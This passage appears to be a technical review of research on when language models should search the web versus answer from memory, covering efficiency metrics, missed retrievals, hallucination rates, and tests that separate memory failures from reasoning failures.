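*AutoSearch* (2026) found that the useful number of searches depends on the question. It made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (2024) search a fixed number of times. On Natural Questions, whose questions usually need one fact, accuracy was close to its best after one search. On Bamboogle, whose questions combine several facts, accuracy peaked after three searches and then fell.

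### Tokens per correctness

Xie and colleagues measure efficiency with tokens per correctness (TPC):

TPC = total cost of all responses ÷ number of correct responses

Cost of a response = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

A correct abstention counts as a correct response. If a model writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches twice per response, its weighted total is 200 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,700. If half its responses are correct, its TPC is 1,700 / 0.5 = 3,400.

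The weight of 500 tokens per search appears to be a mistake. At the prices Xie and colleagues base it on, $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million tokens written, one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. With the corrected weight, the response in the example costs 17,300 and the TPC is 34,600. The published figures therefore greatly understate the cost of search. They are also inconsistent. For o4-mini, the main table gives a TPC of 1,020 with up to 10 searches, while the table on search limits gives 7,490 with up to nine.

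Even with the right token values, TPC can favour a model that should have searched. If a model has lost most of its facts, answering from memory might count as 200 tokens and be right 20% of the time, which gives a TPC of 1,000. Searching might count as 1,700 tokens and be right 85% of the time, which gives a TPC of 2,000, and that is supposed to be worse. The number of extra tokens per extra correct response is more informative. Here it is 1,500 ÷ 0.65, or about 2,300, and a developer can decide whether a correct answer is worth that many tokens.

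A model that never answers also gets an excellent TPC score. Half of OverSearchQA is unanswerable, so a model that reads a 20-token question and writes a 10-token refusal every time has a TPC of 30. The lowest TPC for any real model was 133. TPC counts only correct responses, so it does not distinguish an invented answer from an unnecessary "I don't know". The average payoff, with a stated penalty for errors, separates the two.

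TPC also includes reasoning tokens, so its rise with reasoning effort in o4-mini does not show that the model searched more. The model may only have written more before answering.

### When the passages are useless

A search can also fail on a question the model could have answered from memory. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested how models respond when this happens. The researchers supplied the passages rather than letting the models choose whether to search, so they could control how many passages were relevant. They determined what each model already knew from its repeated answers without any passages.

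Without passages, Qwen2.5 7B (2024) correctly answered 40% of a set of Chinese questions and refused 3%. With ten irrelevant passages that resembled the question, it answered 11% correctly and refused 36%. When one of the ten passages was relevant, it answered 86% correctly and refused none.

The published rates imply that, when given only irrelevant passages, the model refused 36% of the questions it could answer from memory and 37% of those it could not. It refused because the passages were useless, almost regardless of whether it needed them.

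Confidence followed a similar pattern. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B (2024) in English and measured its confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. Excluding refusals, the Brier score was 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages and 0.026 when one of the ten was relevant.

Training could improve the refusals or make them worse. One method taught Qwen to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong in a closed-book test. Given irrelevant passages, the trained model refused 76% of the questions it didn't know, but also 68% of those it did. Another method put irrelevant passages into the training examples and kept the correct answer as the target wherever the model knew it. That model did much better, refusing 58% of the unknown questions and 27% of the known ones. But when a relevant passage was present, it did slightly worse than the untrained model because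 it sometimes refused even though the passage contained the answer.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a rule applied outside the model. The system measured the model's uncertainty without retrieved passages and let it answer from memory if that uncertainty was low. With this rule, the untrained model refused 28% of the questions it knew the answers to, compared with 77% under a single confidence threshold applied after retrieval.

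These results seem to conflict with those of Xie and colleagues, whose models declined less often after searching. The difference probably comes from the passages. A search about tiger eggs returns text about tigers and about eggs, which a model can combine into an answer, whereas Zhou and colleagues chose passages that resembled the question but did not help answer it. A bad search could lead a compressed model to invent an answer to an impossible question, or to withhold a fact that survived the compression.

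### Missed searches in commercial products

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) looked for missed retrieval in commercial products. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on widely known facts and 200 on news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, which was, as far as they knew, after the models' training data ended. Every question included the option "not enough information".

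With their makers' search tools, GPT-5 mini (August 2025) and Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the others. The June 2025 version of Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. On 90 of the 152 questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information", though a search could have supplied it. The published rates imply that it answered about 42 of the rest correctly and 20 wrongly.

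The comparison between products is less reliable than it looks. Pathirage and Srijomkwan meant to tell every model to search only for current information or obscure facts, but a programming error left that instruction out for GPT-5 mini. The instruction may explain some of Mistral Small's reluctance to search, although Grok 4 Fast also received it and still searched. The researchers found the error when they audited their code, along with a faulty search counter for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

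Some of the good decisions about when to search also depended on the question's wording. About 58% of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 general questions. The researchers scored each model from −1 to 1, adding points for searching and answering correctly on news questions and deducting points for most answers given without a search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without.

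Depending on time cues to decide when to search would be a serious weakness after memory loss, because a question about a lost fact such as Napoleon's birth date contains no time cue. A model could score very well on a test built from news and still answer such questions from memory.

### Why a search needs a closed-book baseline

The labels in the news test were assumptions about what models know. Without search, GPT-5 mini answered 37% of the news questions correctly. It attempted 101 and got 72% of those right, far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It may have worked out the answers from the options or known about the events in advance. In either case, some of its searches may have been unnecessary, although the test counted them all as necessary.

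A log of searches has the same problem on a larger scale. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gave models 1,000 user prompts, then reran the prompts that had led to a search, this time with search switched off. Searching generally improved the answers. Answers to the prompts on which models chose not to search scored higher still, possibly because those prompts were easier. The study interprets this result as evidence that models are good at judging when they don't need to search. To support that claim, the researchers would also have to force a search on those prompts and check that the answers did not improve.

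Xie and colleagues came closer to a proper baseline. For each correct response, they made the model answer after fewer searches, down to none, and found the smallest number that still gave a correct result. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. This comparison somewhat overstates the unnecessary searching, because a lucky guess without a search is counted as a question that needed none. It also excludes every question the model got wrong.

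*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested every question under all three conditions: no search, forced search and free choice. One task asked models to describe 500 people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real chats. The table shows five of the seven models and, in brackets, the share of questions on which each one searched.

| Model and release year | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
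|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (2025) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither chose which questions to look up. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as the best policy would have, but it scored the same as without any search, which a tester looking only at its search rate would have missed.

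The last column is an upper limit. It takes the better of two results for each question, and GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so some of that model's apparent room for improvement is chance. The harm from needless searching is easier to see in GPT-OSS-120B. On the 150 questions it answered well from memory, forcing a search made its answer less factually accurate 32% of the time.

A model may have more information about whether it needs a tool than it uses. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these generally predicted the need for a tool better than the models' own statements did. Predicting whether the tool would help was much less reliable, as Ning and colleagues also found in their search experiments. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a similar classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models,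 and that acting on it cut tool calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy. The paper's benchmark deliberately separates easy tasks from hard ones, so the classifier might be detecting difficulty, which stays the same when a model forgets something. Running the classifier on a compressed copy of the same model would show whether it detects lost facts.

### Agents trained on when to search

Developers can also train the decision to search directly with reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes Search-R1 and two other early systems as teaching models to search only when necessary. But Search-R1's reward depends on the final answer and includes no penalty for searching, so the training does little to encourage answering from memory.

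*MetaRAG* tries to tie the decision to what the model itself indicates. At each step during training, the researchers ask the model whether it can answer confidently and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" is likelier, answering counts as consistent, and if "No" is likelier, searching does. The reward is:

Reward = correctness × (1 + 0.1 × share of consistent steps)

Correctness is scored as 1 or 0, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however consistent the steps were. Without this rule, the model could get rewarded for confidently stopping early. The next table compares four methods on Qwen2.5 7B (2024).

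| Training method | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA searches per question | Accuracy on seven sets | Searches on seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 62.3% | 1.65 | 39.6% | 2.61 |
| HiPRAG | 65.8% | 1.79 | 42.9% | 2.17 |
| GiGPO | 65.8% | 0.71 | 43.9% | 1.25 |
| MetaRAG | 67.2% | 1.19 | 45.4% | 1.74 |

MetaRAG was the most accurate. GiGPO, which gives credit to individual steps but does not specifically judge searches, searched least. It averaged 0.71 searches per TriviaQA question, so it answered at least 29% of the questions without searching. The other three each averaged more than one search per question, although these questions usually need only a single fact. Many of these searches were probably needless, since Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, answered 63.6% of a TriviaQA sample from memory in the comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues. Determining how many would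 require a closed-book run on Qwen itself.

The consistency reward seems to reduce searches more than it improves answers. When the researchers removed it from a 3-billion-parameter version, accuracy was 41.9% with 2.14 searches per question, compared with 41.7% and 1.60 with the reward. The reduction is useful, but it depends on the model's "Yes" and "No" being roughly right. A compressed model that still outputs "Yes" about a fact it has lost would skip the search, as it was trained to do.

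A model that decides to search can still fail if its queries are poor. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that five of six agents made most of their errors on questions for which they never retrieved the necessary evidence. All six used the same search engine, and the study attributes these failures to the agents' queries.

### Confident errors in current models

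When a model skips a search it needed, the damage depends on whether it then invents an answer. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, roughly measures this. The original version has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for declining to answer.

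The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partial + declined answers)

The rate is the share of failures (wrong or declined answers) that were wrong, so a model that answers nearly every question correctly can have a high rate and few errors. The rate can also stay flat while a model gets worse. If a model has 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 declined answers out of 100, its rate is 50%. If it then loses 20 facts, and answers half of those questions wrongly and declines the rest, it has 40 right, 30 wrong and 30 declined. The rate is still 50%, but wrong answers have risen from 20 to 30.

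Scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* have risen quickly. In the first results, from November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus (August 2025), scored 4.8. In September 2026, the newly released GPT-6 Astra scored 44. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most scores, so results on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are not comparable with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on v1.1 with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) with 46.

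Models with similar scores can behave very differently. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right, so its score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers are wrong and its hallucination rate is roughly 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its score implies that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, with partial answers or refusals on the rest. With a penalty of 4 points per error, Carbon would average about 0.40 points per question and Fable would average −0.20, which is less than a model that never answered would get.

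GPT-5.5, an earlier model released in April 2026, was worse in this respect. Artificial Analysis reported that it had 57% accuracy on the original questions. karozieminski's newsletter article *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* gives GPT-5.5's hallucination rate as 86%, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, also from April 2026. The two GPT-5.5 figures imply that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered only 6%.

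*Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that the model got 60.1% of a set of 100 hard questions right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Anthropic ran this test without web search, so the 27% reflects errors the model makes when it relies on memory. A search tool might prevent many of those errors or introduce others.

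A small model can hallucinate less often than larger ones. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original AA-Omniscience questions. Its rate was 1%, meaning that it declined or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it failed to get right. Karpathy wants this behaviour from a cognitive core, and it would work well with a system that searches whenever the model declines. But a model that declines almost everything would get the same rate, so a tester would also have to check whether the model still answers the questions it does know.

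## Tests that separate memory failures from reasoning failures

Suppose a user asks a model how old Napoleon was at the Battle of Waterloo. The battle took place on 18 June 1815, two months before his 46th birthday, so the right answer is 45. The model answers 46. Several faults could have produced that answer:

- The weights hold only the year of his birth, and the model assumed a date in the spring (an encoding failure).
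- The weights hold the full date, 15 August 1769, but the question did not bring it out (a recall failure).
- The model searched and got the birth date of the Duke of Wellington, who commanded the opposing army and was 46.
- The model had both correct dates, but it subtracted 1769 from 1815 without checking whether the birthday had passed (a reasoning failure).

A search would probably supply a date that the model lacks or cannot recall, and a better query would avoid the mix-up with Wellington. But searching would not fix the subtraction error. A tester who counts every wrong answer as a memory failure will therefore overestimate how much a search tool can help.

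When a model uses a database, a tester can read what it fetched, as Feldman and colleagues did when they sorted Co-LMLM's errors. A model that answers from its weights leaves no such record, so the tester has to change the question or the prompt and see which changes make the answer correct.

### What a model stores and what it can recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates encoding failures from recall failures with a benchmark called WikiProfile, which has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. A direct question gives the band and asks for the bassist, and a reverse question swaps the two.

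To test encoding, the researchers show the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name would appear. In one prompt the model continues the sentence, and in another it answers a question about the missing name. Both prompts resemble the text in which the fact probably appeared during training. To test knowledge, they remove the passage and ask a direct question and a reverse question, each worded two ways.

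The model answers every prompt eight times, and a language model grades the answers:

Grade = correct answers ÷ (correct + incorrect answers)

A fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage prompts. It counts as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four questions. The rules differ because one successful prompt is enough to show that the weights hold a fact, whereas reliable knowledge should not depend on how the question is worded.

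Calderon and colleagues ran the questions with and without thinking, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. They always tested encoding without thinking, since a model that thinks might work out a fact it does not store. The table shows seven of their 13 models. Its rows add up to slightly less than 100% because it leaves out a few facts that a model got right by thinking even though it failed the encoding test.

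| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure, even with thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
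| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, while GPT-5.2 encoded 92%. When answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about a third. Most of these models' errors were therefore about facts they had encoded.

Calderon and colleagues' figures suggest that larger Gemma models store more facts and also recall a larger share of them. The researchers themselves conclude that greater size increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve what it can recall. Between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%. Of the facts each model encoded, the 1B model recalled about 6% directly, the 4B model 24%, the 12B model 37% and the 27B model 47%. Recall failures still rose with size because the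 larger models had stored more facts that they could then fail to recall.

This matters for models with little memory, because a small model apparently has trouble producing even the few facts it stores. The researchers did not test compressed or unlearned models, so it is unknown whether a large model behaves the same way after compression.

Recall failures were more common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the popular group and 63.3% in the obscure group. A model may therefore need to search for an obscure fact even when the fact is encoded in its weights.

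Reverse questions were also harder than direct ones. GPT-5 reliably answered direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, but reverse questions for only 74%. When the researchers offered four possible answers, the reverse questions were no harder. The models could often pick the band's name from a list even when they could not produce it.

### The need for a search depends on thinking time

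In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step recovered a smaller share. Gemma 3 27B recovered about 21%, by the table's figures.

Whether a question needs a search therefore depends partly on whether the model can think before answering, even if its weights stay the same. If knowing a fact means answering all four questions about it correctly, GPT-5 would need to look up 38% of these facts when it had to answer at once and 16% when it could think first. The 16% is a little too low, because the researchers counted a fact as known if the model got it right either with or without thinking, and thinking occasionally made a right answer wrong.

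Thinking takes time and computation, so the tester can deduct points for it, as for a search. In the earlier example, where an error lost 1 point and a search lost 0.1, searching was worth 0.6 points. Suppose thinking loses 0.05 points. If it raises the chance of a right answer to 90%, it is worth 0.75 points, and the model should think instead of searching. If it raises the chance only to 80%, it is worth 0.55, and the model should search.

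A tester also has to allow the same amount of thinking in the closed-book run and the run where the model may search. Otherwise, if a model recalls Napoleon's birth date only with the extra thinking allowed in the search run, and sensibly does not look it up, the tester will wrongly count a missed retrieval.

Thinking helps here, which is a little surprising because each question asks for a single fact. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is right by luck. It might let the model infer the fact from other facts, for example that a Manchester band probably played its first show at a Manchester club. Or it might help the model recall the stored fact.

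The models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently, which greater variety in their answers would not explain. By contrast, prompting the Gemma models to reason step by step raised the chance that at least one answer was right but made the models less reliable overall, which looks like the result of greater variety.

Inference is harder to rule out. Thinking recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded, as expected if thinking mainly helps recall. But a model that never stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The researchers acknowledge this and prefer the recall explanation because it is simpler.

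*Thinking to Recall* (2026) also attributes the gains mostly to better recall, rather than to breaking a question into parts. It tests two explanations for the better recall. The first is that extra text gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the text contains. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with a short dummy text. The second is that the model writes down related facts that make the right one easier to produce. According to Calderon and colleagues, the results support both explanations.

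If related facts help, false ones could do harm, and a model with damaged memory is likely to write more of them. A model trying to recall Napoleon's birthday might first state the wrong birthplace and then choose a date to fit. *Thinking to Recall* also examines how false facts in the thinking affect the final answer. A tester could check for false facts by comparing a compressed model's thinking with the original model's on questions the original answered correctly.

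### Objections to a definition based on behaviour

WikiProfile uses a model's output to infer which facts its weights store, so it can test commercial models whose weights are secret. But its two passage prompts can miss a stored fact, because a model may have learned it from a text with quite different wording, such as a music magazine's article about Bobby Paterson. For 3.2% of the facts, GPT-5 mini failed the encoding test but answered correctly by thinking, and some of those facts were probably in its weights.

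The passages in the encoding prompts have a median length of about 100 words. If compression makes the model worse at following passages that long, it will fail these prompts even on facts it still holds. The tester could check for this with similar passages that contain the answer earlier in the text.

The difference between the rules for counting a fact as encoded and as known also creates apparent recall failures. Suppose a model is right half the time on every prompt about a certain fact. It then has a 36% chance of passing each prompt, which takes at least five right answers out of eight. The fact has a 59% chance of counting as encoded, because the model needs to pass only one of two prompts, but less than a 2% chance of counting as known, because the model must pass all four questions. The fact will often look like a recall failure even though the model does equally well with and without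 the passage.

Calderon and colleagues tried other thresholds, up to 0.99, and reached the same broad conclusions, but this does not answer the objection because they still required one success for encoding and four for knowledge. The same rule may partly explain the contrast between popular and obscure facts. A fairer comparison would report the average grades with and without the passage.

The requirement to answer in both directions also affects the results. GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions on about 35% of the facts it encoded, but it failed a direct question on only 17%. Someone who asks for Love and Money's bassist is not affected if the model can't name the band when given the bassist. To decide whether a particular question needed a search, a tester should use the model's results on that question rather than on the fact as a whole.

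The grade also ignores responses where the model declines to answer. A model that gives the right answer once and replies "I don't know" seven times gets a grade of 1, the same as a model that is right eight times. Such replies were rare in this experiment, but an unlearned model may decline more than half the time. A tester who uses WikiProfile on such a model has to report separately how often it declines.

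Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts, and developers tend to include it in training data, so the 95% to 98% figure probably does not apply to a company's internal documents or to local history.

### Right answers in the wrong words

Grading can also cause an apparent recall failure. A model was asked what the Washington Square Arch in New York is made of and answered "marble". The answer key said "Tuckahoe marble", so exact matching would mark the answer wrong.

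El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* by limiting what the model can write, without changing its weights. For each question, they take a list of possible answers from the YAGO database. If the question asks who owns something, the list contains every owner in the database, each under one standard name. The system stores these names as a tree of tokens. As the model writes, it can choose only tokens that continue one of the names, so it cannot give a vaguer answer or add an explanation.

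The researchers tested models on 19,137 questions, many with several right answers. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives.

| Model | Free answer | Any of 3.6 million names | Names that fit the type of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

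El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that standard tests underestimate what models know. The middle column suggests that only part of the gain comes from wording. When the 70B model could choose from 3.6 million names, its score rose by 3.5 points. It rose another 10.2 points when the list was narrowed, but a narrower list also gives the model information. A model that is unsure who broadcast a television series has an easier task if every name on the list is a broadcaster. For the 8B model, wording accounts for more of the gain, 8.3 of 12.2 points.

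A more lenient grader would also have scored the free answers higher. WikiProfile's grader has a label for answers that are correct but less specific than the answer key, and it would probably have given "marble" that label.

This method is most useful for checking whether compression destroyed facts or only changed how a model words its answers. If a compressed model does much worse than the original when answering freely but just as well when choosing from all 3.6 million names, it has probably kept the facts. The shorter lists are closer to a multiple-choice test, so they measure what the model can recognise, which may be more than it can produce for a user.

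### Supplying the facts

A tester can separate memory failures from reasoning failures by asking each question twice, once closed-book and once with the necessary facts in the prompt. If the model is wrong closed-book but right with the facts, it presumably lacked only the facts. If it is wrong both times, missing facts can't be the only cause.

In an invented example, a model answers 30 of 100 two-step questions correctly closed-book and 70 correctly when given the facts. This suggests that 40 of its closed-book failures came from memory and 30 had other causes, which could include bad reasoning, misreading or errors in the answer key.

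The 40 is a net figure, like the gain from forced lookups. Supplying the facts might have corrected 44 answers and made 4 correct ones wrong, so the tester should compare the results question by question.

Some of the 30 remaining failures may also involve memory. A model that has lost Napoleon's birth date and fails to check whether his birthday has passed will get the Waterloo question wrong in both runs. The test counts the wrong answers that supplying the facts alone would correct, which helps predict what a search tool could do. The tester has to ask for each fact separately to count how many the model has lost.

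The more serious problem is that supplying the facts also removes the step of working out which facts are needed. To answer whether Napoleon's mother outlived him, for example, the model has to identify her as Letizia Bonaparte and realise that it needs both dates of death. If the prompt gives those dates, the model only has to compare 1821 with 1836. If the model could have recalled both dates but didn't think to compare them, the test would wrongly record a memory failure.

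It can help to add a third run in which the prompt names the facts the model needs but does not give their values. The figures below continue the invented example.

| What the prompt contains | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 30 |
| The question and a list of the facts needed | 42 |
| The question and the facts themselves | 70 |

On this reading, 12 of the 40 failures occurred because the model did not work out which facts it needed, and the other 28 were memory failures. Even this division is uncertain, because a list of the needed facts may also help the model recall them, as related facts seem to do during thinking. For those 12 questions, the tester can ask for each fact separately. If the model produces all of them, it had the facts but did not combine them.

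The supplied facts should also look like what a search would return. Two short sentences with the right dates are much easier to use than a long page that mentions several people's birthdays, so a model's score with short, clean facts usually overestimates how often it would be right after a search (*r* in the earlier scoring formulas). An exception is when a search returns a page that states the answer outright, for instance that Napoleon was 45 at Waterloo.

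A model may also keep to an answer from memory that conflicts with its prompt, as the comparison model did in the KARLA experiment. This is a different kind of memory problem, because the model used an outdated or damaged fact when the prompt supplied a better one.

The test becomes more informative when the tester runs it before and after memory loss. These figures are also invented:

| Version of the model | Right closed-book | Right with the facts supplied | Difference |
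|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| Compressed | 30 | 70 | 40 |

Compression lowered closed-book accuracy by 30 points, but that test alone can't separate lost facts from weaker reasoning. With the facts supplied, the compressed model is still 15 points behind the original, so compression must also have damaged its ability to read or reason. Perfect lookups would correct many of its wrong answers, but they would not make it as accurate as the original.

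### Sorting failures in an external memory store

The same causes of error occur in agents that keep notes outside their weights. These agents save parts of a conversation and retrieve them later, so a tester can inspect each stage. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) inspects these stages to trace errors to their source.

Their benchmark tells a memory system made-up personal facts and later asks a question about them. A language model then compares the original facts with everything in the store and everything the system fetched. It makes four checks in order:

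1. Does the store contain any trace of the fact? If not, it is a storage error.
2. Did the important details survive? If not, it is a summary error.
3. Did the system fetch the entry for this question? If not, it is a retrieval error.
4. Did the model use the entry correctly? If not, it is a reasoning error.

Thorne, a made-up character, builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. A memory system stored that he builds them and that he keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would start one at 5 out of 10, the model answered "probably not" and suggested that he might tinker instead. The right answer was a definite no. This is a summary error because the stored text didn't contain enough information for a definite answer.

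Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems and found that most errors came from summaries and retrieval, while reasoning errors were rare. They also tested a simple system that stores every conversation word for word, which rules out storage and summary errors. It did best on questions like the one about Thorne, but it often failed to fetch all the facts when a question required several scattered ones.

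Using a stronger language model inside the memory system did not generally improve the results, which suggests that not every wrong answer comes from bad reasoning.

Each failure is counted at the earliest stage that went wrong, so the order of the checks affects the counts. If the summary lost the threshold, the test can't show whether the model would have applied it correctly. The fair measure of reasoning is therefore the error rate among cases that passed the first three checks. In a sample that people also labelled, 150 cases passed those checks and none contained a reasoning error. If those cases were independent, the true rate is probably below about 2%. But the questions were easy for GPT-5 mini, the model that answered them, so this result doesn't show that reasoning errors are rare in general.

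That sample is also a weak check on whether the grader can recognise reasoning errors, because it contained none. The grader agreed with the human labels in 358 of 364 cases. Some of the published examples are debatable. Another character, Marek, gives a carved coin only to people who have been his friends for at least seven years, but the stored summary says that after seven years he is "usually ready" to offer it. Asked about a friend of eight years, the model answered "probably", which Garg and colleagues call a reasoning error. That answer seems a fair reading of "usually", and the fault could just as well lie in the summary.

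Retrieving more entries led to more reasoning errors only on a task with questions about people the system had never heard of. With more entries in the prompt, the model sometimes said it did not remember the person and then answered based on someone else's habits. A model that looks up a lost fact and finds only a similar one might make the same mistake.

Garg and colleagues note that their method may be harder to apply to memory held in a model's weights. An external store can list everything it contains, and no such list exists for weights. A tester can still approximate each check:

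| What the tester wants to know | In an external store | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fact there? | Read the store | Have the model complete the original passage |
| Are the details intact? | Compare the entry with the original | Ask for each detail separately |
| Does the fact come up when needed? | Read what the system fetched | Ask direct and reverse questions |
| Can the model use it? | Check the answer against the fetched entry | Supply the fact in the prompt |

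### Knowledge and reasoning as a continuum

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a continuum between memory and reasoning, whereas the tests so far assume that an error belongs to one or the other. The continuum runs from recalling information almost unchanged to having to combine, compare or calculate. Most questions need some of both, and the Waterloo question lies somewhere in the middle.

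The researchers tested 16 models on 24 benchmarks and gave each model one score for knowledge and one for reasoning. Within a family of models, knowledge scores rose with size more consistently than reasoning scores did. This fits the idea that a small model can reason well while knowing little. It is only a correlation, though, because larger models also differ from smaller ones in design and training.

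Telling the models to reason step by step raised the reasoning score in 14 of the 16 models and the knowledge score in 9. This effect on knowledge was weak, whereas thinking recovered many facts in WikiProfile, probably because the models were different. The large gains in WikiProfile came from models trained to think, and prompting alone gave mixed results there too.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models for differences between knowledge tasks and reasoning tasks. One measure of activity in the lower layers did not differ significantly between the two, whether or not every prompt ended with the same word, "Answer:". The measure had at first seemed to vary in an orderly way across benchmarks, but much of that variation disappeared when every prompt had that ending.

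The researchers got clearer results by training a simple classifier to read the right option from a model's internal activity before it answered. The classifier did well on two sets of knowledge questions in all three models tested, but on two sets of reasoning questions it stayed close to chance in two of the models. This is roughly what one would expect if a model has to do further work to reach the answer to a reasoning question. The difference was less clear in the third model, Qwen2.5 7B, where the classifier beat the baseline by 22 points on one knowledge set and by 18 on one reasoning set.

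Qwen2.5 7B varied more in how widely it spread its attention over the earlier text during wrong answers than during right ones. This pattern in the model's internal activity could help testers detect errors, but they cannot tell from it whether memory or reasoning caused an error, because it appeared on science questions, mathematics and logic alike.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the right option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Accuracy on the science questions dropped sharply in all six models, whereas adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option made little difference. The models could evidently recognize a right answer but were much worse at noticing that it was missing. A model that passes a multiple-choice test after compression may therefore still make confident errors when it has to judge whether it knows something.

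### How memory loss can damage reasoning

Memory loss can make a model's reasoning look worse than it is. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of recalling each fact it needs, and compression lowers that to 60%. If a question requires two facts and the failures are independent, the chance of recalling both falls from 81% to 36%. Accuracy on a benchmark of such questions could fall by up to 45 points with no change in the model's ability to reason.

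Memory loss may also damage reasoning itself. The two share the same weights, so compression can affect both. Some of what people call reasoning also depends on memory. Most people remember 7 × 8 instead of working it out each time, and a model may likewise rely on stored results. Goodfire's weight edit damaged arithmetic more than logic, which is consistent with this.

Planning also depends on knowledge. Answering the Waterloo question requires knowing that Waterloo was a battle with a date and that a person's age depends on their birthday. A model without that common knowledge may fail to identify which facts to look up. It would then miss a retrieval because its planning failed, and lowering its search threshold might not help.

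To find out which abilities have suffered, the tester can give the original and damaged models tasks that do not depend on the lost facts:

| Control task | What a fall in accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|
| Calculate an age from two dates in the prompt | Worse arithmetic |
| Follow a chain of invented facts, all in the prompt | Worse multi-step reasoning |
| Find one fact in a passage that contains it | Worse reading |
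| List the facts that a question requires, without giving them | Worse planning |
| Write a search query for a named fact | Worse use of the search tool |

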